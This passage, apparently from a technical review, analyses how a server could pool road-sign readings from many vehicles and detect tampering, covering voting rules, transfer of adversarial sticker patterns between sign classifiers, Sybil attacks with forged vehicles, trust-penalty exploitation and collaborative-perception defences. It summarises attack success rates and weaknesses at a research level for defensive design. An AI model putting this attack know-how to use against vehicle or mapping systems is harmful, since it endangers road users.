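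The weighted soft vote was the most accurate method in all four columns, but in three of them it beat the best single network by less than one point. The majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone on the attacked ArTS images. On the attacked German signs, it also made 338 severe errors, such as reading a low speed limit as a high one, compared with 48 for the weighted soft vote. One likely reason is that when all three networks disagreed, the researchers used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate of the three. An aggregator should treat a three-way split as a warning instead.

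The gain under PGD on the German signs may be partly an artefact. On unaltered images, the weighted vote has the same scores as EfficientNetB0, probably because that network held more than half of the weight. If so, the two should also match under attack, but the weighted vote scored 60.74 percent and EfficientNetB0 55.47 percent. The researchers may have tested the votes and the single networks on different attacked images. The study does not state which network they attacked to make those images, so it does not clearly measure how well voting resists an attack on one classifier.

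The results on unaltered images are better evidence that networks with different designs shared many errors. A majority vote of three can be wrong only if at least two networks are wrong. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on about 0.30 percent of the German signs and 0.02 percent of the ArTS signs. The vote was actually wrong on 2.11 and 0.43 percent, about 7 and 24 times as often.

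Software from different manufacturers probably shares fewer errors than these networks did. Manufacturers use their own training images, cameras, detectors and rules for combining frames, while the three networks had the same training data and received identical, already cropped images. A blurred image could make all three networks misread a sign, but a second vehicle would take its own picture. But manufacturers may use the same public datasets or the same supplier, so an aggregator cannot treat errors from different brands as independent.

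### Alterations that transfer to other classifiers

Transfer is the tendency of an alteration made for one classifier to mislead another. It matters for pooling because it determines whether an alteration affects one software group or most of the fleet.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) measured how often a pattern made to mislead one network also misled another. The pattern was a narrow ring around the edge of a sign, which left the symbol in the middle clear. The researchers trained four networks, GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on the same collection of Chinese signs. In digital tests, patterns made for one network misled another in up to 74 percent of cases. Patterns made for GTSRB-CNN often misled the other three networks, but the reverse was rare.

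The team then printed signs altered to fool GTSRB-CNN on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. GTSRB-CNN misread 78.3 percent of the photographs, ResNet50 51.7 percent, ResNet18 46.7 percent and MobileNetV3 43.3 percent. All four had read the corresponding unaltered signs correctly. A typical attack on the road would probably have lower success rates, because the researchers printed the patterns that had transferred best and photographed them from much closer than vehicles read signs.

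Newer attack methods can transfer to other detectors much better than older ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* compared ways to make an object that detectors mistake for a stop sign. In simulated scenes, an older method succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on the detector it was made for, but only about 5 percent on average on seven others. The paper's own method, which uses an image generator, averaged about 83 percent on the seven detectors it was not made for, ranging from 42 to 100 percent. These objects are fake signs rather than altered real ones, so the figures don't measure how well alterations to a real sign would transfer.

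Results from commercial vehicles are just as uneven. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the only successful alterations worked on one of four vehicle models, while the newer false signs worked on both vehicles tested.

Suppose a fleet has four equal software groups, and each misreads intact signs 5 percent of the time. The next table shows how different levels of transfer would affect the reports. The middle row uses the rates from the printed signs, and the other rows use illustrative rates.

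| Transfer | Misreadings in each group | Wrong reports overall | Best way to detect the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 24% | Compare software groups |
| Medium | 78%, 52%, 47%, 43% | 55% | Compare the error rate with that of intact signs |
| High | 85% in all four | 85% | Compare the readings with a reference record |

In the middle row, most of the reports are wrong, but the disagreement is easy to detect. But the percentages are averages over many photographs, so a rate of 50 percent could mean that a network misreads every altered sign half of the time, or that it always misreads half of the signs. In the second case, whole groups would agree on the wrong reading at some signs and on the right one at others.

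### How to count reports from the same software

The simplest remedy is to give each software group one vote, so that a thousand cars with the same classifier count no more than ten cars with it would. But a group with one vehicle then has as much influence as a group with a thousand, even if that vehicle has a dirty lens. The aggregator also has fewer votes to combine. Suppose a group's majority misreads 1 percent of intact signs and 60 percent of perturbed ones, and groups err independently. Each group that misreads the sign multiplies the odds of tampering by 60. Reaching the earlier threshold of 9.9 million would then take at least four such groups, and four would be enough only if no other group read the sign correctly.

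A compromise is to count each group by its effective number of reports. A single vehicle then counts as 1, and a group with a correlation of 0.3 counts as no more than 3.3, however large it is. The table below applies four rules to the two cases from Toyota's method, treating each model as a software group.

| Rule | Perturbed 30 sign: weight for 30 and 80 | Intact 80 sign: weight for 30 and 80 |
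|---|---|---|
| Unweighted majority | 6 and 8, wrong | 1 and 9, right |
| Toyota's cut of 90% | 6 and 0.8, right | 1 and 0.9, wrong |
| One vote per group | 3 and 1, right | 1 and 1, tie |
| Effective number, *r* = 0.3 | 4.6 and 2.6, right | 1 and 2.6, right |

The effective number gives the right result in both cases, but it would fail at the perturbed sign if only two vehicles from other models had passed, each from a different model, because their combined weight of 2 would be less than the misled group's 2.6. Ideally, the group weights would also reflect accuracy, as the optimal weights in the previous section do for independent reports.

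This method needs the correlation between errors, which the aggregator can estimate from past errors at inspected signs. If vehicles in a software group misread 5 percent of signs, but misread 24 percent of the signs that another vehicle in the group has misread, the correlation is (0.24 − 0.05)/0.95, or 0.2. As with accuracy, many signs are more useful than many reports per sign. If the classifier always misreads 1 percent of signs, a random sample of 200 signs has about a 13 percent chance of including none of them, in which case the correlation would look close to zero.

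A low correlation between two software groups' past errors at intact signs also does not guarantee that they will react differently to stickers. In the printed-sign experiment, the four networks made no errors on the unaltered signs, so there was no correlation to estimate, but all four misread many of the same altered signs.

The aggregator can also run a second classifier on images that vehicles upload. Both classifiers read the same image, so if the vehicle's reads 80 and the aggregator's reads 30, the difference probably comes from the software rather than the vehicle's position or lens. The aggregator needs images only for suspicious signs, and it can add or replace classifiers without updating any vehicle.

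Transfer limits this remedy too. If the fleet ran GTSRB-CNN and the server ran one of the other three networks, the printed-sign results suggest that the server's network would misread roughly half of the altered images. Running all three would help, since they would all misread the same altered image only about 10 percent of the time if their errors were independent, though up to 43 percent if their errors were strongly correlated. Choosing networks trained on different data should reduce the overlap in their errors.

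More images of the same sign do not solve this problem, because the server's classifier can make the same error on each one. When the classifier and the vehicles agree on a reading that differs from the reference record, a person should look at an image of the sign.

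## False reports and attacks on the comparison itself

The calculations so far assume that every vehicle reports what its classifier read. But someone who controls a vehicle's software can send a false reading, and someone without a vehicle may be able to send one from an invented vehicle. False reports can cause an alarm at an intact sign or hide a real alteration. An attacker can also exploit the rules an aggregator uses to ignore unreliable vehicles.

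### Altered sign, faulty vehicle or dishonest sender

A report may differ from the others because of an altered sign, a faulty camera or a dishonest sender. The cause matters because the authority should inspect an altered sign, the owner should repair a faulty camera, and the aggregator should ignore a dishonest sender.

| Cause | The sender's reports on other signs | Other senders' reports on this sign |
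|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Normal | Many deviate, often those with the same software |
| Faulty vehicle | Many deviate | Normal |
| Dishonest sender with one target | Normal | Normal, unless the sender has forged other vehicles |

A careful liar's false report is hard to distinguish from an honest misreading of an altered sign, because in both cases the sender is reliable everywhere else. If only one vehicle with affected software passes a perturbed sign, its honest report looks like a lie. A liar can also make false reports look like the effect of a perturbation by forging ten vehicles that all claim to run the same software.

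### Penalties for disagreement

A common defence lowers a vehicle's weight whenever the majority contradicts it. Suppose the same 20 vehicles pass a perturbed stop sign every day. Twelve misread it, eight read it correctly, and the aggregator halves the weight of each outvoted vehicle once a day. The correct reading's share of the total weight falls from 40 percent to 25 percent after one day and 8 percent after three. The reports then look almost unanimous, although every vehicle still reads the sign just as before. If only eight vehicles misread the sign, they lose weight instead, and the evidence of the perturbation also fades.

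An attacker can use a roadside object to get an honest vehicle penalised, as in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. The most affected defence flagged the targeted honest vehicle in 87.76 percent of scenarios, compared with 12.93 percent without the attack. Most of these tests were simulations.

Wrongly excluding an honest vehicle also leaves the others with less information. The attack lowered average precision by up to 6 points out of 100. This score rises as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. Excluding the targeted vehicle from every frame would have lowered the score by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the detection system.

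The researchers describe a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution. A defence that reacts to small disagreements can catch a subtle lie, but it is also easier to turn against an honest vehicle. They propose that each vehicle mark the regions where its own perception is doubtful, so that the defence ignores them when it calculates trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100 percent. However, a dishonest vehicle could avoid a penalty by marking the regions it had manipulated.

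If stickers caused one software group in a fleet to be outvoted at several signs, the aggregator might similarly discount that group's readings everywhere, including at signs that only this group reads correctly. The aggregator can avoid this by basing weights only on verified signs, as in the calibration described earlier.

### Forged vehicles

In a Sybil attack, one attacker pretends to be many participants. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

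Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, demonstrated the problem on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. They created virtual cars in software and found that one script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. To avoid affecting real drivers, they ran their traffic experiments on empty roads, usually before dawn. With no other users nearby, one slow virtual car made Waze show a traffic jam. In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars sustained a jam even though two fast ones, representing honest drivers, passed every ten minutes.

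This was easier because Waze appears to give extra weight to the larger group of cars when it combines their speeds. For three cars at 10 miles an hour and two at 30, the formula the researchers inferred from their measurements gives 13.2 miles an hour, while a plain average would be 18.

Wang and colleagues proposed that phones record authenticated proof when they are near each other. A virtual car cannot meet a real one, so it can be linked to honest users only through real phones that the attacker owns. But an attacker may own many phones. *Digital Eyes on the Road*, a 2026 paper on navigation services by Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, describes how an artist moved dozens of smartphones along a street at walking speed in 2020, and after about an hour Google Maps showed heavy congestion there.

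Tavori and colleagues argue that a service should check device reports against evidence from the physical world. A software check can show that a phone is genuine, but not where it is, and an attacker can adjust false reports until they look normal. Their system compares TomTom's congestion data with vehicle counts from New York's street cameras. It raises an alarm if the reported congestion stays too high to be consistent with the counts.

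The team tested the system by adding false congestion, on a scale from 0 to 1, to recorded data from Manhattan, but no one attacked the live service. An increase of 0.01 triggered alarms at 18.8 percent of 223 cameras, an increase of 0.05 at 91.5 percent, and an increase of 0.10 at about 99 percent. These rates may be too favourable, because the team left out another 42 cameras with unstable feeds, which could cause alarms even without an attack.

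An aggregator could use street cameras to check whether the reporting vehicles exist. If it received 20 reports about a sign in an hour when a camera counted 12 passing vehicles, at least eight reports would be forged or repeated. It could rarely use the New York cameras to check the readings themselves, because the images are only 352 by 240 pixels and may not include the front of the sign. The comparison also needs an independent source, as Tavori and colleagues point out. A map that the fleet has updated would not qualify.

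Where there is no camera, the aggregator can look for forged vehicles in the reported movements. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) compares vehicles' paths and groups them with DBSCAN. Older methods raise many false alarms because honest vehicles on the same road also have similar paths. The paper's method reduced the false-alarm rate by about 72 percent. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes that roadside units compare claimed positions with traffic density and legitimate vehicles' sensor readings.

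### What a signed report proves

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular certificate and that nobody changed it on the way. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) presented a system for issuing such certificates to vehicles and roadside equipment in the United States. V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, means direct communication between vehicles and their surroundings.

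A signature doesn't show that the sender's camera saw the reported sign. A hacked vehicle still has valid certificates. Liu, Lin and colleagues note in *A Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Connected Vehicles Using Proof-of-Eligibility* that an attacker who takes over a vehicle's software can make it sign false messages without learning the secret key.

The credential system deals with false content separately, by collecting reports of misbehaviour and revoking certificates. The University of Virginia's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Overview* gives examples of false content such as a speed of 150 miles an hour or a position hundreds of miles from the receiver. A false reading of "speed limit 80" is harder to recognise because it is plausible. Revoking certificates for wrong readings would also punish vehicles that honestly misread a sign.

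The number of certificates does not show how many vehicles sent the reports, either. V2X messages are usually unencrypted, so a permanent certificate would make a vehicle easy to track. Vehicles therefore sign with short-term pseudonym certificates, according to slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT, 2026). Each device has several that are valid at the same time, according to *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, a fact sheet from the US government's ITS Joint Program Office. An attacker whose vehicle has 20 valid certificates could use them to send 20 reports about one road sign that appear to come from 20 different vehicles.

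To limit the number of reports per vehicle, someone has to be able to link these certificates. If reports pass through a carmaker's server, the carmaker could count each car once and then remove its identity. The aggregator would have to trust the carmaker to do this correctly.

### Defences from collaborative perception

The consensus method from *Among Us*, the 2023 study of shared lidar data, is called ROBOSAC. A vehicle first detects objects using only its own data. It then picks several partners at random, adds their data and checks whether the new result roughly agrees with its own. If it doesn't, the vehicle picks again. When a share $\eta$ of the partners is dishonest, the probability of finding at least one fully honest group of $s$ partners in $N$ attempts is

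$$p=1-\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]^N$$

If 20 percent of partners are dishonest and the vehicle samples groups of three, seven attempts give it a chance of just over 99 percent of finding a group with only honest partners. In the researchers' test of this case, average precision was 78.0 with three honest partners and 63.5 for a vehicle on its own. An attack lowered it to 39.7 without a defence, and ROBOSAC with seven attempts raised it to 77.3. The method assumes that the vehicle can trust its own data, that the share of dishonest partners is fixed, and that an attack changes the result substantially.

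Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), the method from *All Vehicles Can Lie*, needs no trusted vehicle because it uses the previous lidar frame as the reference. The similarity between successive results was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an attack, and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. For each frame, the software divides the vehicles into two groups and tests each group's combined result. A group with a dishonest vehicle fails the test, so only honest vehicles ever pass. The pass rate also indicates how many vehicles are dishonest. If there are $k$, a random group has about a $2^{-k}$ chance of containing none of them, so a pass rate of 25 percent suggests two.

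With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It identified every dishonest vehicle, but wrongly flagged 6 percent of the honest ones when two of the five were dishonest. With the main detection system, it recovered 79.4 to 86.9 percent of the precision lost to three kinds of attack, although the abstract instead describes these figures as shares of the precision before the attack. Larger groups took longer, about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20. PRBI assumes that the first frame is correct, that the same vehicles stay dishonest and that all vehicles use the same detection model.

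ROBOSAC and PRBI compare whole scenes, so a vehicle that lies about a single object may pass their checks. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reputation based on all of a vehicle's reports has the same weakness. Suppose a vehicle has sent five false reports about one sign and 100 correct reports about others. If its trust score is (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2), the vehicle scores 0.94 overall but only 0.14 for that sign.

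The SABER method keeps a separate score for each combination of vehicle and object. A CUSUM chart detects persistent disagreements, which the software compares with other vehicles' reports. A vehicle's lowest score limits its overall trust. Against attacks that added a single non-existent object, SABER's detection rate was up to 96 percentage points higher than ROBOSAC's, with fewer false alarms. SABER assumes a trusted aggregator and only one dishonest vehicle.

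Each method needs a reference, and for a road sign, each reference can fail in a different way.

| Method | Reference | Equivalent for a road sign | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | The vehicle's own data | A reading by a trusted vehicle | That vehicle has an affected classifier |
| PRBI | The previous frame | Earlier reports about the sign | Someone has changed the sign since |
| SABER | Other vehicles' reports | Other vehicles' reports | The perturbation affects most of them |

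SABER's separate scores would be useful for signs, but its penalty would be risky because an honest commuter whose software misreads one perturbed sign would keep disagreeing with other vehicles about it. An aggregator should treat a low score as a reason to check both the sign and the sender.

Sign labels are also simpler than shared lidar features. Testing vehicles in groups saves work when each test requires combining large amounts of sensor data, but an aggregator can compare every label individually with very little computation. However, lidar features describe a whole scene, including many objects that other vehicles can confirm. A label names only one of a few dozen sign types, so a false one can look exactly like an honest misreading.

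The consensus algorithm of Liu, Lin and colleagues is closer to pooling sign reports because vehicles vote on statements about the road, such as whether there has been an accident. To join the vote, a vehicle must solve a puzzle that requires knowledge of the surroundings. This keeps out forgers who are far away, but not a hacked car at the scene. In simulations, vehicles reached agreement within 9.5 seconds when up to 30 percent of them were compromised.

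The algorithm's guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the vehicles in the minimum group are dishonest or honestly mistaken. In a group of 20, that allows at most six such vehicles. If a perturbation makes eight honest vehicles misread a sign, the guarantee no longer applies, even with no dishonest vehicles in the group.

### Forged reports among twenty

Suppose an aggregator receives 20 reports about a stop sign, some of them forged. As in earlier examples, honest vehicles read an intact stop sign correctly 95 percent of the time and a perturbed one 40 percent of the time. The table shows how many forged reports the attacker needs to succeed more than half the time. The total stays at 20, so each forged report replaces an honest one.

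| Alarm rule | To cause a false alarm | To hide the perturbation | To hide an 80 plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: at least 11 reports differ from "stop" | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Lower threshold: at least 5 reports differ from "stop" | 4 | 13 | 16 |

With a plain majority vote, it is hard for an attacker to cause a false alarm, but three forged reports would hide the perturbation more than half the time. Even without forged reports, the vote would miss the perturbation 24 percent of the time. The lower threshold makes tampering much harder to hide, but four forged reports would probably cause a false alarm.

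Limiting each vehicle to one report makes the lower threshold more practical. If the attacker has only two vehicles, the aggregator misses the perturbation about 0.1 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate at an intact sign rises from 0.3 to 6 percent, far below the 56 percent that four forged reports would cause.

The limit should apply to the whole set of reports rather than to each day. With a daily limit, the attacker's two vehicles could drive past every day on a quiet road with two honest reports a day and supply half of all the reports, however long the aggregator waited.

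Images can reduce the power of forged reports much further. Each vehicle could keep its picture of the sign for a few days, and the aggregator could request a random selection after the reports arrive. Suppose an attacker has forged 13 of 20 reports to say "stop" and hide the stickers on a sign. If the aggregator requests four images, it has an 85 percent chance of getting at least one from an honest vehicle, and if it requests six, the chance is 96 percent. An honest image can show the stickers even if that vehicle's classifier read the sign correctly.

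The attacker would also have to send forged images of a clean sign. A person who saw both versions could not immediately tell which was real, but the conflict would be a good reason to inspect the sign. Conversely, a few false readings of 80 would be weak evidence of tampering if the images showed an intact stop sign.

An image does not prove that a report is true, because senders can reuse old pictures or generate new ones. The aggregator can compare the shadows, weather and road surface with those in other images from the same hour. A small crop of the sign would protect the privacy of people nearby, but it would remove many of these details. One compromise is to request the crop first and the full image only if the crops conflict.
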